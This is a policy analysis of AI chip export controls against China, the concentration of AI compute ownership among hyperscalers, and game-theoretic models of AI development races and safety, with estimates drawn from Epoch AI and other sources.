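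China can stay so close with a tenth of the world's AI compute partly because a developer needs enough chips for one strong model, not as large a share of the world's chips as its rival has. Under the assumptions that Sastry and colleagues used for GPT-4, Horinger could repeat that model's training in about ten days, though Huawei's less mature software would probably slow it down. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* therefore argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips at one developer.

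Followers also have less to discover, because they can read published methods, copy features of released models, and use distillation to get some of the results of their rivals' training. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) credits DeepSeek's success at low cost to better use of memory and to synthetic data (training data generated by other models).

These advantages may not last as training runs grow. When CSIS wrote, the largest American clusters had about 100,000 chips, which China could match by pooling its supply. Today, a run the size of Colossus 2 would require more than half of the compute that ChinaTalk counts inside China. CSIS expects a single frontier run to need millions of chips by 2030, when smuggled and older chips would no longer be enough.

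Scarce chips already limit what Chinese developers can do with a good model. If two companies have equally capable models but one has ten times the chips, that company can serve roughly ten times as many users and run roughly ten times as many agents, which are copies of the model that carry out long tasks by themselves. It can also try more ideas in small training runs before committing to a large one, which may help it find the next improvement first.

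Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have complained publicly about limited compute, according to the Hudson Institute. China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, though low prices and free models explain some of that difference. The shortage doesn't prevent mass use altogether, since ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has 345 million monthly users. It is easier to see abroad, where Huawei shelved plans to sell AI chips because Chinese customers wanted more than it could make (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

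### Whether the controls slowed China or spurred it on

The strongest evidence that the controls slowed China is in manufacturing. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can't buy EUV machines and fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. The memory controls limit how many chips Huawei can finish. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. By 2025, only two of the notable models developed entirely in China had used Chinese chips for training, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025).

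Opponents of tighter controls, including Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang, argue that they speed up China's move to self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American chips. There is evidence for this too. Z.ai, a developer on a US blacklist, has built a one-gigawatt data center that uses only Chinese chips and switched on part of it, according to *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026). The Chinese government has drafted a $295 billion plan for a national network of AI data centers with 80% domestic chips, though James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, doubts that Chinese factories can supply it by 2028.

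The shortage of Nvidia chips may help Huawei most in software. Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia chips have to make Huawei's chips work, and the faults they find help Huawei improve the next version. Epoch AI thinks this could raise performance faster than the specifications suggest, but says Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them.

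Chatham House makes the broader criticism that policymakers treat chips as a permanent chokepoint even though smuggling is widespread, better algorithms reduce the hardware a model needs, and countries gain from using AI as well as from building the best model. The point about algorithms is only partly convincing, since American developers can use the same improvements on many more chips. The point about using AI is stronger for small models that run on ordinary devices than for large ones, which need AI chips every time someone uses them. Chatham House wants governments to supplement export controls with limits on large training runs and checks on who uses advanced models through the cloud.

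Both accounts can be right, because different controls act on different parts of the industry. The ban on Nvidia's best chips gives Huawei customers, while the controls on equipment and memory limit what it can sell them. For now Huawei sells everything it can make, so letting more Nvidia chips into China would take few sales from it. Over several years, though, guaranteed demand could pay for factories that China would not otherwise have built. Beijing's reluctance to allow imports of Nvidia's H200 suggests that loosening the controls might not undo that effect. Lohn thinks Chinese leaders may fear relying on technology that a foreign government could cut off in a crisis.

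The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that Chinese companies pay about 60% more for compute than they would without the controls. They also spend about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies. Together these figures imply that American companies buy about 6.4 times as much compute. If the extra cost disappeared and spending stayed the same, the gap would shrink to four times, so by this estimate most of it comes from lower Chinese spending. But spending might rise without the controls, since some Chinese companies may be spending less because they can't buy the chips they want.

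A better estimate would have to account for how much Chinese companies would have spent if they could have bought chips freely, and how many Nvidia could have sold them while packaging and memory were scarce for everyone. It would also need reliable figures for chip smuggling and rental, and a way to estimate how much the extra chips would have improved Chinese models. The hardest part is estimating how large China's own chip industry would be today if Nvidia had kept its Chinese customers.

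In Rhodium Group's scenarios, if Washington enforces strict controls, the compute installed in the United States in 2030 is 17 times what Chinese companies can use if China's chip production grows slowly, and 5 times if it grows fast. Under a looser policy, the ratios are 5 and 3. Strict controls therefore preserve a larger American lead at either rate of growth. But if strict controls caused Chinese production to grow fast, and looser ones would have kept it slow, the ratio would be 5 under either policy.

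## Who owns and who uses the world's AI chips

Outside China, a handful of American companies own most AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic, which train some of the most capable models, own almost none of the chips they use.

### How Epoch AI counts the chips

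Chip companies don't publish lists of their customers, so Epoch AI uses revenue to estimate who owns the chips. It estimates how many AI chips Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei have supplied since 2022, then divides them among the buyers. Google's and Amazon's own designs are easy to assign. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-center revenue. It divides that half using analysts' estimates and checks the result against what the buyers say they invest. For example, analysts had put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-center revenue. Epoch AI raised this to about 13% for 2025, because the lower figure would have meant that Nvidia's share of Meta's investment was shrinking during an AI boom.

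Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world total of roughly 20 million. Epoch AI converts other chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds on 8-bit numbers, which ignores differences in memory and software.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts the technology company that controls a chip as its owner, even though outside investors own part of some data centers and lenders hold others as collateral. It counts rented chips as the cloud company's, not the customer's. It also counts chips from when the supplier books the sale, which can be months before anyone switches them on.

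The size of the five companies' share is less certain than the trend. An issue of Epoch AI's newsletter puts their share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%. The ownership data stop at the end of 2025, and the signs since then are mixed. In the quarter to January 2026, the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's data-center revenue fell to slightly over half, as other customers' purchases grew faster. But according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, shipped Google's TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the quarter before. Some of those TPUs may belong to other companies, since Broadcom had planned to start selling them directly to customers such as Anthropic.

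### What the developers use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimated how much compute five American developers were using for research, training and inference combined at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
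| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

SpaceXAI's figure is the most reliable, because most of its chips were in two data centers that Epoch AI tracks closely. Epoch AI bases OpenAI's figure on the electrical capacity OpenAI has disclosed for the data centers it uses, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are much rougher, because neither parent company reveals how it divides its chips between its AI lab and the rest of its business.

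Converting these numbers into shares of world compute requires a guess about how many of the chips sold were already running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the working total at 16 million H100-equivalents if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. That gives OpenAI a share of 11% or 15%, and the five developers together 38% or 51%. The five therefore probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, though slow installation would put them at about half. They are only the largest American developers, and including Chinese companies near the frontier would raise the total.

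The rest of the compute has many uses. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and both Google and Meta use large numbers of chips to choose which advertisements and posts people see. Smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and researchers in biology and robotics also use AI chips.

Use of AI chips may soon become more concentrated. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in 2025 while the world's stock tripled, and Anthropic was probably growing even faster. If the two companies together started with 20% of the world's compute and kept quadrupling it each year while the world's stock kept tripling, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration, not a forecast. Investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI doubts that growth on this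 scale can last unless AI greatly speeds up the economy.

### What an owner can do to a tenant

When a developer rents chips, the cloud company that owns them decides how much capacity to build, which chips to install and what to charge when the contract ends. The cloud company may also be a competitor. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic while its own lab, DeepMind, trains rival models, and DeepMind can't use the chips that Anthropic has rented.

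Owners have the most leverage when chips are scarce. Rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. That spring Anthropic agreed to pay xAI, another AI developer, up to $15 billion a year to rent all of its Colossus 1 data center, which holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. The deal could cost more than twice what Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2025.

Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. The developer may not control the chips that do this work, and so may be unable to move them to research. The terms vary, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). OpenAI received 20% of the revenue when Microsoft ran its models until a renegotiation in April 2026, and now receives none. Anthropic books all the revenue from such sales, pays for the compute and gives the cloud companies part of the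 profit. Their share came to $360 million in 2025, or 8% of Anthropic's revenue.

Developers can reduce this leverage by using several suppliers. OpenAI, which once depended heavily on Microsoft, now also rents from Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. Anthropic has added CoreWeave and SpaceX to Amazon and Google. How easily a developer can leave a supplier depends partly on the type of chip. Many cloud companies offer Nvidia chips, but Trainium is Amazon's own. Trainium probably made up about half of Anthropic's capacity, measured by power, at the end of 2025. One Amazon campus in Indiana had Trainium chips equivalent to about 470,000 H100s, roughly 40% of all the compute Anthropic used. To leave Amazon, Anthropic would have had to find as much compute elsewhere and adapt its software to different chips.

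Amazon would have lost a lot too. Anthropic is by far the largest outside customer for Trainium and may have been using more than half of the current generation. A cloud company with one large customer can't easily threaten to cut it off, at least while other cloud companies have chips to offer. Long contracts, which OpenAI reportedly prefers, also protect a developer from sudden price rises, but they make it slower to leave.

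### Countries and governments

A country can be connected to AI chips because their owner is headquartered there or because the chips are physically there. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) applies this distinction to the whole AI industry. Swiss companies, for example, hold nine positions in the supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Liu and Turobov warn that neither connection by itself gives a government control.

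For the United States both connections lead to similar figures. China's share varies more.

| What is counted | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Compute by owner's headquarters, end of 2025 | Over 70% | Just over 5% |
| Compute by where the chips ended up, since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Performance of known GPU clusters by location, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |

The ownership figure for China leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling equals about 3% of world compute, which would raise China's share to around 8%. ChinaTalk's total for China of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which includes rentals, would be about 14% of the world's stock. The cluster data cover only systems that researchers could verify, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in such data as lower bounds.

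Governments own very little of this compute directly. Epoch AI names no government among the large owners, and its "China" category consists of purchases by Chinese companies. About 21% of the world's compute belongs to owners other than the five hyperscalers, xAI and the Chinese buyers. That share includes everything owned by smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, other businesses, universities and governments outside China. Germany, Japan and France used to be among the leaders in high-performance computing, much of it in public research centers. Epoch AI found that they now play only a marginal role in AI clusters, largely because technology companies have built so much more.

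Several governments are trying to change this, usually by supporting companies rather than buying chips themselves. According to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, public and private projects will give Europe about 2 gigawatts of AI data centers by the end of 2026 and almost 21 by 2031, when France would have 37% of the total. Two gigawatts is about what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. The forecast assumes that companies will complete most of the projects they have announced.

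The United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. G42, a state-backed Emirati company, is building it, but American companies are to run much of the computing. The war in Iran has made such plans riskier, and Epoch AI thinks a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI. India's government mostly subsidises the rent that start-ups and researchers pay for chips in private data centers. The Emirati and Indian governments gain some say over who gets compute, but both still need foreign chips, and the Abu Dhabi campus also needs foreign operators.

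### Eight firms or two countries

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of squared percentage shares, shows how much the unit of counting matters. Epoch AI's figures allow a rough calculation by firm. Meta's 2.3 million H100-equivalents are about 11.5% of the total, which leaves 34.5% for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle combined. The table assumes that these three have equal shares.

| Owner | Share of world compute | Contribution to the index |
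|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle | 11.5% each | 397 |
| Meta | 11.5% | 132 |
| xAI | 2.8% | 8 |
| Chinese companies | 5% together | 0–25 |
| All others | 21% together | Small if there are many |

The total is about 1,160, equivalent to a market with 8.6 equal-sized owners. The true figure is probably higher, because Microsoft owns more than Oracle and some of the "others" may be large. But under assumptions that fit Epoch AI's data, it could hardly exceed 1,500, equivalent to about seven equal-sized owners. Under US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800.

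The index by country adds together the shares of each country's companies before squaring them. The American companies in the table have about 74% and the Chinese ones 5%. If all the other owners were scattered across many countries, the index would be about 5,500, equivalent to 1.8 equal-sized countries. If they were all American, it would be about 9,050, equivalent to 1.1 countries. Counting chips by location gives the equivalent of 1.8 to 1.9 countries. Counting smuggled chips as China's barely changes any of these results, because even a Chinese share of 8% would add only 64 points to the index.

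The same chips belong to the equivalent of seven to nine firms, or of fewer than two countries. The country figure is the better guide to who holds power over AI only to the extent that a government can direct the companies within its reach. If American companies can refuse their government's orders, or challenge them in court and win, the number of firms matters more.

### How much of this the export controls explain

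Export controls can explain some of the gap between the United States and China, but much less of the concentration among firms. German, Japanese and French companies could buy Nvidia's best chips throughout the period Epoch AI studied, but they still own few of them. Concern about concentration also predates the controls. The Dutch competition authority began studying the cloud market in May 2021, seventeen months before the first broad US rules on AI chips.

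As a rough estimate of the controls' effect, suppose that without them Chinese companies would own 15% of the world's AI compute instead of 5%, with the total supply unchanged and everyone else's share reduced in proportion. American companies would then have a little over four times as much as Chinese ones, close to the ratio that the AI Futures Project's figures imply if China's extra costs disappeared. The five hyperscalers would still own about 64%. Ownership would be as concentrated as if ten or eleven firms held equal shares, instead of eight or nine, and the equivalent number of countries would rise from 1.8 to 2.2.

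Money is a more important cause of the concentration among firms. In 2025 Microsoft invested about $110 billion, Google $90 billion and Meta $72 billion, though not all of it went on AI. Few other companies can spend that much every year. The largest buyers also ordered early. According to Epoch AI, Google had ordered 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, worth about $15 billion, by August 2024, and Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell hardware by January 2025. They later cancelled or delayed some of these orders. But while memory and packaging are scarce, a company that can commit billions of dollars a year ahead gets chips that a smaller one would have to wait for.

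Epoch AI's comparison of the four largest owners shows that Google leads because of its custom chips, called TPUs. They make up almost 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents, and without them Google would own less compute than Meta. Taking the TPUs out of the data lowers the firm index from about 1,160 to 880, a bigger drop than from tripling China's share. Removing them this way overstates their effect, because Google would surely have bought more Nvidia chips if it had no design of its own.

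The need for electricity gives an advantage to companies that secure sites early. Oracle leased more than 2 gigawatts of US data-center capacity between November 2023 and January 2025, more than any other company, and soon became one of OpenAI's main suppliers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts of power if recent growth continued, nearly five times what OpenAI used in all its data centers at the end of 2025.

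The controls could start to have a larger effect on the number of firms. Under the November 2026 rule, buyers need licences in five countries unless their parent companies are American. The rule came too late to affect any of these figures.

### The competition critique

Some critics see concentrated compute mainly as a problem of market power. Vipra and Myers West made this case in *Computational Power and AI*, written in 2023 for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. They argued that a start-up couldn't afford to build its own data centers, so it had to accept credits or a partnership from a large cloud company. Once it had built its product around that company's systems, moving became expensive. The cloud companies could then charge high prices, and a failure at one could affect everyone who depended on it.

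Vipra and Myers West also thought concentration influenced what kind of AI people build. A company that has spent billions on data centers has a reason to favour ever larger models, because they use the capacity it has paid for. They added that cloud companies were releasing products too early to protect their position. If so, having few owners doesn't by itself make them cautious.

Later events support part of this argument. The hyperscalers' share has grown since 2023, and the leading independent developers still rent nearly all the chips they use. But lock-in has been weaker for the largest customers than the critique suggested. OpenAI, for example, has moved from one main supplier to several. A start-up that spends a few million dollars a year has far less bargaining power.

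In 2023 regulators in the United States, Britain and France were also examining the cloud market. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority concluded in July 2025 that customers found it hard to switch providers, and recommended a closer investigation of Amazon and Microsoft. In the United States, Federal Trade Commission staff reported in January 2025 that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could raise switching costs and give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers. The European Union's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers leave. Such rules make it cheaper for a developer to move its data and software, but a developer that needs half a million chips can move only to a company that has that many available.

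## Whether fewer competitors means less reckless racing

Competition authorities want cloud customers to have more suppliers, but many people who worry about AI accidents want fewer developers at the frontier. They argue that developers with fewer competitors feel less pressure to skip safety tests. If so, controls that keep developers few make a disaster less likely, whatever their effect on the distribution of power.

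### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this argument mathematically. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level *c* between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner's safety level is *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

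A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill largely decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting safety.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's skill, even its own. All teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, its chance of causing a disaster rises by ε. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. If μ and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, which gives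 a 50% risk of disaster, and five teams each choose 1/5, which gives an 80% risk.

If every team can see every other team's skill, the most skilled team always wins. It takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the second team to cut safety and overtake it. That level is the gap in skill between the two, divided by *e*. The average gap is μ/3 with two teams and μ/6 with five. The formulas give these risks of disaster:

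| Enmity and importance of skill | What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, μ = 1 | Nothing | 50% | 80% |
| *e* = 1, μ = 1 | Its own skill | 67% | 83% |
| *e* = 1, μ = 1 | Everyone's skill | 67% | 83% |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 4 | Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 4 | Its own skill | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 4 | Everyone's skill | 12% | 27% |

In one row of the table, five teams are slightly safer than two. When teams know only their own skill, the weak ones take the risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. At *e* = 0.5, this effect makes five teams safer than two once μ passes about 3.8. The risk there is only about 5% with either number of teams, so the exception applies to races that are already fairly safe.

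Information raises the risk in most of these cases, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. When teams know nothing, the risk depends on enmity (*e*) and the number of teams (*n*) only through their product, so halving enmity reduces the risk as much as halving the number of teams. At μ = 1, halving enmity would cut the risk for two teams from 50% to zero.

### Close rivals and distant ones

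When skills are public, the number of teams matters only because a larger group is more likely to have two teams close together at the top. If five teams have skills of 0.95, 0.90, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and *e* = 1, the leader's safety level is 0.05, so the risk is 95%. Removing the three weakest teams doesn't change the risk, but removing only the second-best widens the gap at the top to 0.45 and cuts the risk to 55%.

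US export controls mostly hold back Chinese developers. If OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are one another's closest competitors, pushing Chinese developers further back doesn't change the gap between the leaders. But the model assumes that every team feels the same enmity towards every other. An American company, or its government, may mind losing to China far more than losing to another American company. In that case, a distant Chinese developer could matter more than a close American one.

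Leaders can also misjudge how far apart they and their rivals are. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) describe how Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production in the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

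Their mathematical model adds luck to the earlier one. A parameter they call decisiveness sets how likely a small advantage is to win the race. When the slightest advantage always wins, the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues. When luck matters more, a state gains less by cutting safety, so both states take more care. States cut safety sharply if they can see that they are close in the race, and compete less if they can see that they are far apart. On balance, open information lowers the risk unless decisiveness is high.

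Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a version in which the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Each state then takes fewer precautions, because they partly benefit its rival and can't remove the danger from its rival's tests. This weakens the case for ignoring distant competitors. A careless developer in fourth place is harmless if only the winner's AI is dangerous, but not if its own experiments could get out of control.

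A developer that is behind may also gamble. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time. Each can deploy it early or wait until it knows how to do so safely. In one example, a state that deploys the best version it can build runs an 11% risk of disaster, but once it knows more, it can deploy an equally powerful version at a 1% risk. A laggard still deploys early if it badly wants to avoid losing and its inferior version has a good chance of winning. The leader may then hurry too, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

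In those conditions, a tie is safer than a gap. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard has little chance even if it cuts corners, the laggard waits, so a gap is safer. With three states, having one leader and two laggards is safest when enmity is fairly low, and a three-way tie is safest when enmity is high and the laggards' technology works well.

A chip control that puts a hostile competitor slightly behind could therefore make it more reckless than if it were level, while one that puts it far behind could make it give up or turn to sabotage. Chinese developers have strong models but a small share of the world's chips, so they seem closer to the first case than the second. It is hard to tell from outside whether their government thinks losing would be nearly as bad as a disaster.

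### From three developers to two, and from two to one

Most of these models describe a single decision to take a risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead models how fast labs go during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable. Going faster improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research, and the lab bears only part of the danger it adds.

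Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, where a total hazard of *H* gives a probability of disaster of 1 − e^(−*H*), with e here the base of natural logarithms. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers this hazard by at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate, κ the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, and π the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs and Gan's values, the hurdle is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month. With one lab, the second term disappears and the hurdle falls to 0.25%. A rule that sets one speed for all the labs to maximise their joint payoff also has a hurdle of 0.25%.

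| Labs | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| One, or several under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These numbers illustrate a scenario and do not estimate the real risk. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and fitted the strength of the contest to match. He also assumes that each lab keeps its own compute when others leave and that, if all labs move at the same given speed, total danger doesn't depend on how many there are. If each lab instead carries a fixed danger, adding labs can make each one slow down, but total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

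Going from three labs to two removes 22 percentage points of risk, and going from two to one removes another 47. These percentages are less useful than the pattern, which is that most of the safety benefit comes from the step that concentrates power most. A binding common rule would achieve as much with three labs still in business. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also suggests that cutting the field to two is not enough, since the two competitors it models always deploy sooner than would be best for everyone.

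In Gan's model, even a large number of labs wouldn't race if they all published their findings about capabilities immediately. None could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. But real companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign competitors could read whatever they published.

### What the leading American developers have done

If a small field were enough to prevent racing, the handful of American companies at the frontier should have been able to slow down when they thought it necessary. In 2023, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

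Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

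In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a passage in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Pachocki expected voluntary slowdowns to become common.

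That September, Anthropic's chief executive argued that developers must improve models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX voiced support. Two weeks later, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, so Gan expects it to reduce some risks without slowing the race.

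Companies have an interest in blaming competitors for choices that also make them money, so their statements alone are weak evidence. Anthropic's decision to abandon a written pledge is stronger evidence, because it embarrassed a company that sells itself on safety. There is also some evidence of restraint, since Anthropic gave up sales by restricting access to Mythos, but holding back a finished model doesn't slow research on the next one.

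This evidence suggests that five or six frontier companies are enough for a race. It can't show whether twenty would have raced harder, because nobody has observed the same technology with more competitors.

### Whether a leader would spend its lead on safety

Supporters of the controls can accept much of this and still reply that the lead is what matters, because a developer well ahead of everyone else can stop to fix a problem and still finish first. In the two-country model of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a lead gives the leading country time to respond because the follower must first close the gap. A follower that does most of its own research closes the gap faster than one that relies on what spreads from the leader.

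As a rough guide, Gan's numbers imply that each month of delay near full speed lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.083. If the leader were the only source of danger, using a three-month lead entirely for delay would cut a 75% risk to about 68%. If all labs slowed down together, he calculates that a twelve-month delay would cut it to 47%. A lead of a few months would therefore reduce the risk but leave most of it in place.

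A little experimental evidence suggests that being ahead makes people more careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played in pairs, choosing repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but raised that player's own risk of a setback. Participants who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. They were also more likely to choose it after their opponent had.

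The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned hypotheses had failed. The effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses, and it seemed to vanish among players who had just made an unsafe choice. Each player's risk also fell only on that player, whereas an AI disaster would harm everyone.

One reason a leader might use its lead this way is fear for its own future. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits. If the danger is high enough, the leader advances a chosen distance beyond what is safe and then, though no law or promise requires it, pauses until either safety research or the follower catches up. If the danger is low, both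 firms race. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is stable, and what each firm does depends on what it expects the other to do.

Their formulas give a rough estimate of how risky racing must be before the two firms jointly gain from restraint. Suppose that racing together would make both firms' profits grow by 10% a year, and that safety research advances half as fast as capabilities can. The firms would then jointly gain from slowing capabilities to the pace of safety research if racing carried an effective disaster risk above 5% a year. A firm that breaks away gains more than that 10%, because its rival stays behind, so restraint is harder to keep up than the joint calculation suggests.

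This kind of restraint depends on what the leader believes about the danger. The firms in the model consider only their own lost profits, not the harm to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time before deploying them, because a firm can build a lead before its rival responds.

Leaders may also use safety progress to go faster. In one of Gan's cases, more productive safety research would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their original speed. They speed up instead, so the risk falls only to 66%.

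Anthropic's recent position comes close to a real test of whether a leading developer would slow down for safety. According to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the company was winning the race when its chief executive called for a slowdown. Yet the essay's three-part plan was to regulate the whole industry, and the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested earlier that year that no single company could slow down without regulators. Anthropic's old pause pledge was a commitment of the kind that might have led a leader to use its lead for safety, but the company could cancel it at any time.

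The lead that chip controls protect belongs to the United States, not to any one developer. If OpenAI paused for three months, the length of the American lead over Chinese models, Anthropic or Google could pass it long before a Chinese company did. American developers could use that lead to work on safety only if they all followed a common rule, whether the government imposed it or the companies agreed to it. So far US officials have mostly described the lead as something to keep. A wider lead would weaken one of the reasons Amodei gives for building AI at all, that abstaining would leave the technology to authoritarian powers, but American competitors could still take a cautious company's customers.

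## How long a lead in chips lasts as a lead in capability

Chip controls limit how many chips a rival has. How far and how long its models trail depends on how fast AI is improving, how quickly methods spread between developers and how much of the research AI can do itself.

### Converting chips into months

A developer can train a better model by using more chips or by getting more out of each one. Effective compute combines both by multiplying the amount of compute by the efficiency of the algorithms. A method that halves the operations needed for a given performance doubles a developer's effective compute, just as doubling its number of chips would.

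Suppose a leader has *R* times as much effective compute as a follower, and both multiply theirs by *g* every year. After *t* years the follower has *g*^*t* times what it has today. It reaches the leader's present level when *g*^*t* = *R*, so

*t* = ln *R* / ln *g*.

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold. At that rate, a tenfold lead in compute equals about 17 months of growth. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, the combined growth is fifteenfold a year and the same lead equals about 10 months.

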